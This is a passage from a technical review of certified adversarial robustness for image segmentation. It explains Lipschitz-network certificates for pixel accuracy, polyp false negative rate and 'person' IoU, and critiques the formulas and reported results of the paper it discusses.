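| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Hashemi and colleagues note that the guarantees differ, but that difference alone could explain the whole result. Even at a radius of 0.82, a uniformly drawn perturbation changes a typical colour value by less than a tenth of a grey level. Nearly all pixels keep their predicted class under such a small change, just as the network in Xie and colleagues' experiment withstood a randomly shuffled attack. The uncertified share of pixels barely grows as the radius increases almost fivefold, which also suggests that the samples are far from any perturbation an attacker would choose.

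### Small proofs or large samples

The argument for exact methods is that an attacker can choose any permitted image, so a guarantee must cover all of them. These methods can also return a counterexample for an engineer to inspect. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that designers can help by building networks that are easier to verify. But the proofs depend on complicated software. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

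Hashemi and colleagues argue for probabilistic assurances where deterministic methods are computationally intractable. Their method works with any architecture and analyses the network as it is, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from training with noise. It suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, provided that the sampling distribution resembles the real one, a condition that is hard to meet. In one experiment they darkened bright pixels independently of each other, which would almost never produce a real shadow because shadows darken neighbouring pixels together.

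For worst-case metrics, the argument for exact verification is stronger, because the conformal guarantee gives no lower bound on the worst-case score and so cannot replace a certificate for pixel accuracy, FNR or IoU. Exact tools are still far from handling images the size of street scenes, so a valid lower bound for those images currently has to come from smoothing or from a network whose sensitivity is limited by design.

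## Lipschitz networks: certifying pixel accuracy in one forward pass

A Lipschitz network's outputs provably cannot change much when its input changes slightly, so it can be certified in one forward pass. That pass gives the labels and their margins, and simple arithmetic turns the margins into a bound, without noisy copies of the input or a solver. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes this as the known way to get a guarantee by design that takes the least computation. Researchers have used the idea for classifiers since 2018. Massena and colleagues extended it to segmentation, trained a network for street scenes and published their code.

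### How far all the logits can move together

A network f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$\|f(X')-f(X)\|_2\le L\,\|X'-X\|_2$$

for every pair of images. Here f(X) stands for all the logits at all the pixels, written as one long vector. For a 1024 by 1024 image and 19 classes, the vector has 19.9 million entries. An attack of size ε can move this vector by at most Lε in total, so if the logits at some pixels move a lot, the rest must stay almost where they were.

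Write α for the change in the logits. Every permitted image produces some α no longer than Lε, so a minimum over all such α covers every attack:

$$h_\varepsilon(X,Y)\;\ge\;\min_{\|\alpha\|_2\le L\varepsilon}h\big(f(X)+\alpha,\,Y\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on the network only through L and its output on the clean image. The remaining problem is to find how many labels can change when a list of numbers changes by a total length of Lε.

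At a single pixel, the winning logit leads the runner-up by the margin m. An attacker who lowers the winner by a and raises the runner-up by b needs a + b ≥ m. The shortest such change splits the work equally, with a = b = m/2, and has length √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. Since the logits move at most L times as far as the image, the perturbation of the image must have a length of at least

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

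This is the pixel radius. The pixel with logits of 4.1 for road and 3.6 for sidewalk has a margin of 0.5, so its radius is 0.35 if L = 1 but only 0.0035 if L = 100.

For several pixels, the squares of these lengths add up, because each pixel has its own entries in α. An attacker who flips every pixel in a set P must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{\omega\in P} r_\omega^2\;\le\;\varepsilon^2.$$

Squared lengths also added up in the example of 16 regions with separate receptive fields, because the attacker had to change separate parts of the input. Here they add up over separate parts of the output. These are always separate, so the inequality holds even if every label depends on the whole image.

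### Filling the attacker's knapsack

Computing the certificate now requires finding the largest set P that satisfies the inequality. In the slides *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena (2026), the paper's first author, presents this as a knapsack problem, in which each pixel uses some of the attacker's limited budget and yields a profit. Knapsack problems are hard in general because the most valuable items may also use the most budget. For pixel accuracy, all pixels are worth the same, so the attacker does best by first taking those that use the least budget.

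The full procedure is:

1. Run the network and compute the margin at every pixel.
2. Set the radius to zero where the label is already wrong, and to m/(√2·L) everywhere else.
3. Sort the radii from smallest to largest.
4. Add up their squares for as long as the total stays within ε².
5. Count the pixels included in the sum. At most this many can be wrong under attack, and the share left over is the certified pixel accuracy.

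A graphics card can do the sorting and adding in parallel, so the certificate takes hardly any time beyond the forward pass.

Suppose a network labels five pixels correctly and the attack budget is ε = 0.08, so that ε² = 0.0064:

| Radius | Squared radius | Running total | Within 0.0064? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | yes |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | yes |
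| 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0086 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0186 | no |

The attacker can flip at most three pixels, which gives a certified accuracy of 40%. A per-pixel bound compares each radius with 0.08 separately, so it counts four pixels as lost and certifies only 20%.

The difference is much larger in a real image. If all pixels have the same radius r, flipping n of them costs nr², so

$$n\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^2,$$

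whatever the size of the image. With r = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, at most 100 pixels can flip, whether the image has ten thousand pixels or a million. The per-pixel bound would certify none of them, because every radius is smaller than the budget.

In practice, radii vary between pixels, and the smallest ones matter most. If the radii in a 1024 by 1024 image are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the attacker can flip about 6.6% of the pixels at ε = 0.1, 10.5% at ε = 0.2 and 16.6% at ε = 0.4. Even a small attack can flip the many pixels with almost no margin, but each further pixel uses more of the perturbation budget, so certified accuracy drops steeply at first and then flattens as ε grows.

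The collective count matters more for a network with a single Lipschitz constant L for its whole output than for most networks. Suppose that the labels of 10,000 truck pixels depend on one small patch, and that a change of length 5 to this patch turns them all into "car". If L = 1, the whole output can move by at most 5, so the root mean square of these pixels' radii is at most 5/√10,000 = 0.05. A per-pixel bound at ε = 0.1 may then certify none of these pixels. If the radii are all exactly 0.05, the collective bound shows that at most four pixels can flip, and that flipping all 10,000 takes a budget of at least 5, which matches the length of the change to the patch.

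If both the attack and the Lipschitz constant used the l∞ norm, the collective count of certified pixels would be no higher than the per-pixel count. That norm limits each logit separately, so every pixel's logits could change by the full Lε at the same time.

### The budget that breaks a required accuracy

The same sorted list answers the question of how large an attack has to be to push pixel accuracy below a required level γ. Among N pixels, accuracy falls below γ only when more than (1 − γ)N of them are wrong. The attacker therefore needs at least

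$$n_\gamma=\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor+1$$

wrong pixels, and the cheapest way to get them is to take the ones with the smallest radii. With r₍₁₎ ≤ r₍₂₎ ≤ … for the sorted radii, the budget needed is at least

$$R_\gamma\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n_\gamma} r_{(k)}^2}.$$

If the clean accuracy is already below γ, all the radii in this sum are zero, and so is the bound.

Massena and colleagues print the number of wrong pixels as γN, rounded up, instead of one more than (1 − γ)N. The two roughly agree when γ is near one half, but the printed version is unsafe for a strict requirement. Let γ be 80% in the five-pixel example. One wrong pixel leaves accuracy at exactly 80%, so two are enough to break the requirement, and the guaranteed budget is √0.0025 = 0.05. The printed formula uses four wrong pixels and gives √0.0086 ≈ 0.093. An attack of length 0.06 might then succeed even though it is within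 the printed formula's budget. For γ well below one half, the printed formula makes the guarantee weaker than necessary.

This looks like a slip in the notation. When the requirement is on the false negative rate, γ is a share of wrong pixels, so a count based on γN is correct. The bound on the false negative rate uses the same sum, restricted to the true pixels of one class. The bound on class IoU is slightly more complicated because false positives also lower IoU.

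### Output changes that no image can produce

The bound covers every change to the logits up to length Lε, but an attacker can only produce changes that result from altering the image. In a 1024 by 1024 image, the attacker controls 3.1 million colour values, while the output has 19.9 million logits, so the attacker cannot move the output in most directions. The calculation also assumes a worst case that changes the logits of the weakest pixels just enough to flip them and leaves all other pixels untouched, whereas a real perturbation also changes the logits of pixels it fails to flip.

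Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose both have a margin of 0.06 for road over sidewalk and depend on the same colour value. Brightening it by t lowers the margin of pixel A by t and raises that of pixel B by t, with each of the four logits moving by t/2. The output then moves by √(4 · t²/4) = t, so L = 1 and both radii are 0.06/√2 ≈ 0.042. The bound and the truth compare as follows:

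| Budget ε | Pixels lost according to the bound | Pixels an attack can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 2 | 1 |

At 0.05, the bound allows a change that moves only pixel A's logits, but brightening always moves both pixels' logits. At 0.07, it allows both labels to flip at once, although one flips only with a brighter value and the other only with a darker one.

The constant L also loosens the bound, because it has to hold for every image and every direction of attack, while the network may respond much less to a perturbation of a particular image.

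Massena and colleagues accept this looseness in return for speed. They suggest tightening the bound by adding constraints from receptive fields. This wouldn't help in the two-pixel example, because both labels depend on the same input. It could help with distant pixels if the network classifies them from different parts of the image.

### Building a network with a known constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get. The product of the constants of successive layers is a valid L for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1.

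For an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 30 layers can double the length of some input, the product is about a billion, and a margin of 5 certifies a radius of about 0.000000003. The true constant may be much smaller, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. But Brau and colleagues point out that even the exact constant would not give large radii if training has not pushed the decision boundaries away from the images.

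It is better to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but the layer can still shrink most of the signal that passes through it. If each of 30 layers shrinks the useful signal to 90% of its length, only 4% reaches the output. The margins shrink with it while L stays at 1, so the certificate becomes much weaker.

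Massena and colleagues therefore use orthogonal layers, which preserve a signal's length as far as the layer's shape allows. These layers also make the certificate tighter. Brau and colleagues note that if a single smooth score decides between two classes and its gradient has length exactly 1 around the decision boundary, the certified radius of a nearby input equals its true distance from the boundary.

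The architecture is a version of DeepLabV3, a network whose dilated convolutions sample the image at spaced-out positions and so take in a wide area with few weights. It runs several of these convolutions in parallel, with different spacings, and joins the results. Massena and colleagues compared three architectures on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of cats and dogs, using several loss functions and types of layer. On average, DeepLabV3's mIoU was 1.9 points higher than U-Net's and 3.3 points higher than that of FCN, an older convolutional design.

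Orthogonal convolutions alone don't keep the constant at 1, because DeepLabV3 also contains operations that combine or rescale signals.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. If the input moves by d, both terms can move by d in the same direction and their sum by 2d, so the network has to halve the sum. In general, it divides a sum of N branches by N. Concatenating N branches requires less scaling. The squared lengths of their changes add up to at most Nd², so the concatenated vector moves by at most √N·d, and dividing by √N is enough. Four concatenated branches, for example, need a factor of one half. These factors are chosen for the worst case, so they weaken the signal more than necessary if the branches rarely all move by the full amount.

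Batch normalization subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which speeds up training in ordinary networks. In a Lipschitz network the division is a problem, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 makes every change ten times larger. Massena and colleagues keep only the subtraction, called batch centring, which doesn't amplify changes. To stop the signal from shrinking, they rescale the feature maps so that their root-mean-square value stays stable. A fixed rescaling factor multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constant L, so the radii don't change as long as L includes the factor.

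Enlarging the feature maps to the size of the image needs similar care. When one value is copied into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, a change to it becomes 64 equal changes with a combined Euclidean length eight times the original, so the copies have to be divided by 8 to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. The bound still gives the right perturbation size for flipping the whole block, because 64 pixels with an eighth of the margin each require as large a change together as the original value did. But the bound also includes the case where a single pixel flips under an eighth of that perturbation, which is impossible when all 64 hold the same value. Upsampling therefore makes the bound more pessimistic, especially if many blocks lie close to a decision boundary.

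Massena and colleagues leave out attention, the main component of transformers. Standard attention multiplies its inputs by weights that also depend on those inputs. Its output can change faster as the inputs grow, without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Researchers have begun to develop versions that do. Until those work well for segmentation, this kind of certificate is not available for the standard vision transformers that SegCertify and its denoising variant can use unchanged.

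### Keeping the layers orthogonal during training

Ordinary training steps would soon destroy the orthogonality of the weights. The network therefore stores unconstrained weights and converts them into orthogonal ones before using them. The conversion is differentiable, so training can adjust the unconstrained weights through it. After training, the converted weights are fixed, and the network runs like any other.

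Massena and colleagues measured the extra cost on the pet images at 128 by 128 pixels:

| Images per batch | Unconstrained, batches per second | Lipschitz, batches per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.58 | 5.33 | 2.36× |
| 100 | 3.94 | 3.62 | 1.09× |

They say the difference arises because the conversion happens once per update, however many images the batch contains. On his website, Massena also says that the orthogonal convolutions match ordinary ones in time and memory when batches are large.

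That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A fixed overhead per update should add the same time to every batch, but the calculated overhead is 108 milliseconds for a batch of 30 and only 22 for a batch of 100. Perhaps another bottleneck, such as loading the images, hid part of the conversion time in the larger batches.

For street scenes, they used batches of only 8 images, which together contain as many pixels as 512 of the pet images. The conversion is therefore probably a small part of each training step, even though the network for street scenes is larger. They trained this network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images.

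### Trading accuracy for margin

Dividing all the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same labels. The certified radii also stay the same, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant. Limiting the constant therefore doesn't restrict which labels a network can produce, but it does stop training from widening the margins by scaling up the logits. Wider margins require a different function, which may label fewer pixels correctly.

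Massena and colleagues control this trade-off with a temperature τ in the training loss, which multiplies the logits before the usual cross-entropy. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a temperature usually divides the logits, so high and low are swapped.) For two classes, the loss at a pixel with margin m is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau m}\big),$$

where m is negative if the label is wrong. Training pushes each margin upwards in proportion to the slope of this function. The push on a correct pixel with a margin of 0.1, relative to the push on a wrong pixel with a margin of −0.1, is e^(−0.1τ):

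| Temperature τ | Push on the correct pixel, relative to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 61% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% |

At a high temperature, pixels that are correct by a small margin soon have little effect on training, so it mostly fixes mistakes, which favours accuracy. At a low temperature, training keeps widening the margins of correct pixels, even if some difficult pixels stay misclassified as a result. Massena and colleagues set the temperature τ to 20 for Cityscapes and to 5 for the pet images and a set of medical images.

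To find out how much accuracy the constrained layers can reach, they also trained a Cityscapes version at a high temperature and compared it with the same architecture built from ordinary layers:

| Network | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, trained for accuracy | 92.07% | 51.80 |
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55 |

The constrained network loses 2.3 points of pixel accuracy but 12.8 points of mIoU, so the loss probably falls mainly on rare classes and small objects. Training with noise for SegCertify reduced both measures more, but it started from a stronger baseline.

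Rescaling the logits never changes a label, so the gap in the table must come from the particular layers or from how well they train. Better layers could therefore close some of it. The fixed scaling of branches and the missing batch normalization are obvious possible causes, but the comparison changes all the parts at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of each.

The certificates come from a different version of the network than the one with 92.07% accuracy, whose decisions Massena and colleagues describe as too brittle to certify a meaningful accuracy at any budget that matters. The formula for the radii allows an attack of 0.1 to flip a tenth of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image if the weakest 104,858 pixels have a root-mean-square radius of about 0.0003, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.0004 when L = 1. Training purely for accuracy does not discourage margins that small. At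 τ = 20, the network has somewhat lower clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at a budget of 0.1 is close to SegCertify's.

### Stability: a certificate without true labels

Certified accuracy requires the true labels, which are unavailable while a car or an endoscope is running. Massena and colleagues therefore define stability, the share of predictions in a chosen set of pixels that cannot change under attack, whether or not they are correct. It is calculated like certified accuracy, except that misclassified pixels keep their radius of m/(√2·L) instead of having it set to zero.

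Suppose that in the example with five pixels, the label with the radius of 0.10 is wrong. For certified accuracy, its radius becomes zero, so the pixel counts as lost before any attack. The attacker's budget still covers the pixels with radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the certified accuracy at ε = 0.08 falls from 40% to 20%. The stability remains 40%, because two labels, including the wrong one, provably stay the same.

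Lipschitz networks can also be used to compute "stability@50", a lower bound on the budget needed to change at least half of the predictions. Massena and colleagues plotted it against mIoU for a small network trained on the pet images to show that the choice of training loss affects where the network falls on the trade-off between the two.

The chosen pixels can also form a single object, such as a connected group of pixels that the network labels "person". The certificate then gives a lower bound on the budget needed to change the labels of most of the object's pixels. If a group has 400 pixels with a radius of 0.004 each, changing 90% of them takes a perturbation of at least √360 × 0.004 ≈ 0.076. For a nearby person of 10,000 pixels with the same radii, the bound is 0.38. At equal margins, the guaranteed budget grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is smallest for distant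 people, who cover the fewest pixels.

Massena and colleagues use this on Cityscapes to display only the groups of pixels that an attack needs a budget of at least 0.1 to change. Software can choose the groups after seeing the prediction and check any number of them. Unlike SegCertify's tests, the Lipschitz bound needs no correction for the number of groups checked, because it holds with certainty for all groups at once. However, each group's figure assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that group, so the figures don't describe a joint attack on several objects.

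Stability also applies to an image that an attacker has already changed. The certificate computed on the camera image covers every image within ε of it, including the unaltered scene if the attack stayed within ε. A stability of 80% then means that the network would have given at least 80% of the pixels the same labels without the attack. But if the attack has erased a pedestrian, the group of pixels labelled "person" no longer exists, so its stability can't be checked. The missing pedestrian can only show up as road pixels with low stability, and these may look no different from the many pixels along kerbs and in shadows where the network is unsure for harmless reasons.

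## False negative rate: the polyp detection experiment

Polyps are growths on the lining of the bowel, and some turn into cancer. Doctors look for them with a camera during a colonoscopy, and a segmentation network can help by outlining them on the screen. Missing a polyp is worse than raising a false alarm, because the doctor can check a false alarm with a second look, while a missed polyp may stay in the patient. Yet missing a small polyp barely lowers pixel accuracy.

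The same attack can also raise the FNR more when the polyp is small. Suppose every pixel of a 256 by 256 image has a radius of 0.005, so an attack of 0.1 can flip at most 400 pixels. Accuracy then falls by no more than 0.6 points. If all 400 lie in a 1,600-pixel polyp, its FNR rises by 25 points, and a 400-pixel polyp could be missed entirely.

### Counting only the polyp's pixels

Massena and colleagues bound the FNR by applying the sorting argument for pixel accuracy to only the G pixels that truly belong to the polyp. If the network already misses M of these without an attack, and the attacker's budget can flip at most k of the others, the worst-case FNR satisfies

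$$\text{FNR}_\varepsilon\le\frac{M+k}{G}.$$

Pixels outside the polyp drop out because their labels don't affect the FNR, so the worst attacker spends nothing on them.

For example, suppose a polyp has eight pixels. The network misses one, and the others have radii of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. An attack of size 0.07 has a squared budget of 0.0049. The squares of the three smallest radii add up to 0.0038, and the fourth would raise the total to 0.0074. The attack can therefore flip at most three pixels in addition to the one already missed, so at most four of the eight can be wrong and the FNR is at most 50%.

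This is an upper bound on the FNR, although Massena and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds. Their description fits 1 − FNR, the share of polyp pixels the network still detects, and the budget needed to reach a given FNR. In the example, an FNR of 75% requires six missed pixels. One needs no perturbation, and flipping the five easiest of the others takes a budget of at least √0.0138 ≈ 0.117.

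### Results on Kvasir-SEG

The experiment uses Kvasir-SEG, a set of 1,000 colonoscopy images, each with a hand-drawn mask. According to *Kvasir-SEG* (2019), which introduced the dataset, gastroenterologists at a Norwegian health trust collected and verified the images. *RRTS Dataset* (2025) notes that the images include difficult cases, such as flat or partly hidden polyps. *Real-Time Polyp Detection, Localization and Segmentation in Colonoscopy Using Deep Learning* (2020) reports 700 large polyps, 323 medium ones and 48 small ones of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

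Massena and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, whereas the originals range from 332 by 487 to 1920 by 1072. A region of 64 by 64 pixels shrinks to about 1,660 pixels in total if it comes from the smallest original, and to about 130 if it comes from the largest.

The network is a Lipschitz-constrained DeepLabV3, trained at the low temperature that favours wide margins over accuracy. One forward pass takes about 0.05 seconds, or 20 images per second. With a fixed budget, the certificates are:

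| Attack budget ε | FNR is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.768 |
| 0.3 | 0.871 |

With a fixed level of harm, they are:

| FNR the attacker wants to reach | Mean budget needed is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.423 |
| 0.85 | 0.563 |
| 0.95 | 0.675 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is enough to change about 5,850 of the image's 196,608 values by one grey level each.

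The published figures start at ε = 0.1 and omit the FNR without an attack, which would show how much of the 0.612 bound there comes from ordinary mistakes. This clean FNR can't be above 0.612. The bound rises by 0.156 from the first budget to the second and by 0.103 from the second to the third. If it also rises by at least 0.156 between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, the clean FNR is no higher than about 0.46, but this is only an extrapolation.

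Massena and colleagues also show a single image on which a smaller version of the network has a clean FNR of 0.01. They certify that no attack with a budget of 0.25 can raise it above 0.14. The averages at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 suggest that a typical bound at 0.25 is above 0.8, so this image is far from typical.

Laousy and colleagues had earlier used smoothing to certify segmentation of colonoscopy images, but they reported Dice scores, which are not directly comparable. Brau and colleagues cite the Lipschitz work as an application to reliable medical segmentation. The medical evidence is still thin, consisting of the six figures above and a few example images.

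### Why the two tables seem to conflict

In the first table, the certified FNR is 0.768 at a budget of 0.2, but the second table gives a mean budget of 0.423 for a lower FNR of 0.7. Linear interpolation between the first table's entries would give a budget of about 0.16 for that FNR.

The two kinds of certificate always agree on a single image, but their averages over several images may not. In an invented example, image A has a polyp of 100 pixels, and the network finds all of them, each with a radius of 0.01. Image B has a polyp of 1,000 pixels. The network misses 500 of them and finds the other 500, each with a radius of 0.05.

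| | Image A | Image B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible FNR at ε = 0.2 | 100% | 51.6% | 75.8% |
| Budget needed for an FNR of 70% | 0.084 | 0.707 | 0.395 |

These means are close to the published ones. Image A raises the mean FNR, and image B raises the mean budget. An FNR can't exceed 100%, so image A has an FNR of 100% at ε = 0.2 whether its polyp disappears at 0.1 or at 0.19. A budget has no upper limit, so a few very robust images can raise the mean by any amount.

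The published figures imply a similar spread, provided that both tables average over the same images. The mean bound at ε = 0.3 is 0.871 and no bound can exceed 1, so at least 57% of the images must have a bound of 0.7 or more. For these images, the certificate does not rule out an FNR of 70% at a budget of 0.3, which is well below the mean budget of 0.423. The remaining images must therefore have a mean budget of at least 0.58.

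A mean budget therefore gives no guarantee for a single image. In the example the mean is 0.395, but a budget of 0.1 may be enough to erase the polyp in image A. The mean budget gives no guarantee for the average FNR either. An attacker can reach a mean FNR of 70% over both images by flipping 90 pixels in image A and leaving image B alone, because B already has an FNR of 50%. That takes a budget of 0.095 on A and zero on B, or 0.047 on average. The mean of 0.395 applies only if the attacker has to reach 70% in every image.

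A low percentile of the budgets, such as the budget that 95% of the images can withstand, would be more informative, as would the share of images whose FNR provably stays below 70% at a given ε. Both follow from the sorted radii with almost no extra computation.

### Averaging over images or over pixels

For the two invented images at ε = 0.2, the mean FNR is 75.8%, while the pooled FNR is 616/1,100, or 56%. Massena and colleagues don't state which they use for the first table, but it is presumably the mean, since they compute the worst case image by image.

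Both are valid upper bounds and both follow directly from the per-image counts. If Nᵢ is the largest possible number of missed pixels in image i and Gᵢ the number of true ones, then over n images

$$\text{mean FNR}\le\frac1n\sum_i\frac{N_i}{G_i},\qquad \text{pooled FNR}\le\frac{\sum_i N_i}{\sum_i G_i}.$$

This works because every Gᵢ is fixed, so one more missed pixel worsens the total by the same amount whatever happens in the other images. The worst case for the dataset is therefore the sum of the worst cases for each image.

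For polyps, the mean is the better choice, because a small polyp can be as important as a large one. But it still obscures the result for a small polyp that shares an image with a large one. Some images contain more than one polyp, since the size counts above add up to 1,071 polyps in 1,000 images. Restricting the certificate's count to the pixels of one polyp gives a bound for that polyp alone.

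### False alarms

A bound on the FNR does not limit false alarms, and it is easy to improve by allowing more of them. Adding a constant b to the polyp logit at every pixel leaves the Lipschitz constant L unchanged. It raises the margin of every correctly detected polyp pixel by b, which increases that pixel's certified radius by b/(√2·L). With a large enough b, the network labels the whole image as polyp and has a certified FNR of zero. A certified FNR therefore means little without a measure of false alarms on clean images, and Massena and colleagues report no such measure alongside their certified FNR.

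Conformal risk control, a statistical method popular in polyp segmentation, adjusts the same balance deliberately. As *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains, it labels a pixel as polyp if its predicted probability is above a threshold, which it sets using images with known masks. With 500 such images and a target FNR of 10%, the average FNR on them must be at most 9.82%, slightly below the target to allow for the limited sample. The expected FNR on a new image is then at most 10%.

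That is much better than 61%, but it applies only to new images of the same kind as the calibration images, which excludes an attacker's images. It is also an average, and *ReCIRC* (2026) points out that such a guarantee can protect easy images more than necessary while the FNR on difficult ones stays above the target. The mean certified FNR has the same weakness.

The number of false alarms can vary a lot at the same guaranteed FNR. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), accounting for the FNR target while training a polyp network cut the false positive rate by 23–42% on average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets a separate target for the false discovery rate, the share of pixels labelled as polyp that are healthy.

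For a Lipschitz network, sorting the radii of the healthy pixels also gives a bound on the false positive rate, the share of healthy pixels labelled as polyp, because the number of healthy pixels is fixed too. But the false negative and false positive bounds each assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on one kind of mistake, so together they overstate the damage a single attack can do. The false discovery rate is harder to bound because its denominator changes with the predictions.

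### Is a bound of 61% useful?

At ε = 0.1, at least 39% of a polyp's pixels stay correctly labelled on average. That could be enough to draw a doctor's attention to the right spot, but it is far too little to outline a polyp before removal.

Even the first use assumes that the average is representative. If 0.612 is a mean over images, 61% of the polyps could be missed completely while the network finds every pixel of the rest. For individual images, the figure establishes that at least 39% keep some correctly labelled polyp pixels, perhaps only a few. At ε = 0.3 that share drops to 13%, for an attack that could change just 3% of the colour values by one grey level.

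The true worst case may be much better than the bound, because the certificate allows for changes to the logits that no real image can produce. Massena and colleagues used only pictures of cats and dogs to test how close attacks come to their bounds, so the size of the gap is unknown for polyps. The experiment shows that a network can produce a non-trivial FNR bound at close to video speed, but 0.61 is too weak to serve as a safety margin in an examination.

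## Class IoU: the "person" class in street scenes

Unlike the FNR, class IoU also counts false alarms. Massena and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for it and compute the bound for the Cityscapes class "person".

An attacker can therefore erase true pixels, add false ones, or do both with one perturbation. Every changed label lowers pixel accuracy by the same amount, but its effect on IoU depends on the kind of change and on the changes already made. If the IoU is N/D, erasing one true pixel lowers it by 1/D. Adding a false pixel lowers it by about N/D², which is 1/D multiplied by the IoU. Adding a false pixel therefore lowers the IoU by about 90% as much as erasing a true one when the IoU is 90%, but only about 10% as much when the IoU is 10%.

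### The attack as a fraction

Suppose G pixels of an image truly show a person. After an attack, e of them have some other label, and f pixels of other classes have the label "person". The erased pixels still belong to the true area, so they stay in the denominator:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{G-e}{G+f}.$$

Each change uses up some of the attacker's budget. By the same argument as for the pixel radius, erasing a true pixel takes a perturbation of at least a, and adding a false one takes at least b, where

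$$a=\frac{z_{\text{person}}-z_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt2\,L},\qquad b=\frac{z_{\text{top}}-z_{\text{person}}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Here z_person is the person logit at that pixel, z_other is the highest logit of any other class, and z_top is the highest logit overall. The attacker needs no perturbation for pixels that the network gets wrong without an attack, so a is zero for a missed person pixel and b is zero for an existing false alarm.

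Let p = 1 for each true pixel that ends up with another label and q = 1 for each false person pixel, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best result is then at least

$$\min_{p,q\in\{0,1\}}\ \frac{G-\sum p_\omega}{G+\sum q_\omega}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum a_\omega^2\,p_\omega+\sum b_\omega^2\,q_\omega\le\varepsilon^2 .$$

Massena and colleagues call this a linear fractional program, because it minimises a ratio of two linear expressions.

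The IoU bound from SegCertify was so weak because it had to treat every uncertified pixel as a possible person. The cost b avoids this. Suppose a pixel has logits of 3.1 for road, 3.0 for sidewalk and −2 for person, and L = 1. Its radius is only 0.07 because road and sidewalk are almost tied, but turning it into a person takes a perturbation of at least 5.1/√2 ≈ 3.6. The program therefore never counts it as a false alarm at any budget of interest.

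### Trying every split of the budget

Massena and colleagues solve the program by going through the possible numbers of erased pixels. For each number, they erase the cheapest true pixels, spend what is left on the cheapest false ones and compute the IoU. The lowest value they find is the certificate. (Their appendix describes the two steps as increasing the numerator and decreasing the denominator, which is the wrong way round.)

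For example, take four true pixels, all correctly labelled, with squared erasure costs of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The four cheapest candidates for false pixels have squared costs of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the squared budget is 4:

| True pixels erased | Budget left | False pixels added | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/6 = 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | none (cost 7) | – | not affordable |

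The worst-case IoU is 40%. An attacker who only erases pixels can lower it to 2/4, or 50%, and one who only adds pixels can lower it to 67%.

This search finds the exact minimum of the program, although it checks only a few of the possible attacks. If an attack erases e true pixels and adds f false ones, replacing them with the e true and f false pixels that use the least budget leaves the IoU the same and cannot increase the total budget used, so only those pixels need checking. Once e is fixed, every extra false pixel lowers the IoU, so the attacker should add as many as the remaining budget allows. An image with 10,000 person pixels therefore needs at most 10,001 splits, one for each value of e. As e grows, the remaining budget shrinks and f cannot rise, so after sorting the true and false pixels by the budget they use, a single pass along the two lists covers every split.

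The search is exact only for this relaxed problem, which lets the attacker move the logits in directions that no real image may produce. The value of b can also be slightly too low. If building has a logit of 3.0, vegetation 2.9 and person 1.0, the formula gives 1.41, the length of the change that brings person and building to 2.0, but vegetation would then win. The smallest change that brings person level with the highest logit moves all three to 2.3 and has length 1.59. Underestimating b makes the certificate more pessimistic but keeps it valid.

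### A missing factor in the printed costs

The costs in Massena and colleagues' appendix differ from those above. The appendix sets the cost of erasing a pixel to z_person − z_other and the cost of adding one to z_top − z_person, without dividing by √2·L as the main text does for the same kind of gap. If L = 1, the printed squared costs are twice as large as they should be.

This error is unsafe because it makes attacks look harder than they are. In the example with four true pixels, if every pixel change were counted as using twice as much of the attack budget, the attacker would appear able to erase only one pixel and add one, for an IoU of 3/5. The certificate would then guarantee 60%, although the correct bound is 40%.

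The main text derives the factor correctly for pixel accuracy and stability, so this may be only a slip in the appendix. The appendix doesn't specify which costs were used to compute the published IoU figures. If the printed costs were used, each figure applies to a budget smaller than the listed one by a factor of √2. For example, the figure listed for ε = 0.1 would hold only up to ε = 0.071.

### The result on Cityscapes

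These are the published bounds for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The last column estimates the correct bound in case the code used the printed costs, by interpolating between the published values:

| Attack budget ε | Certified "person" IoU, as published | If the factor is missing from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% | about 29% |
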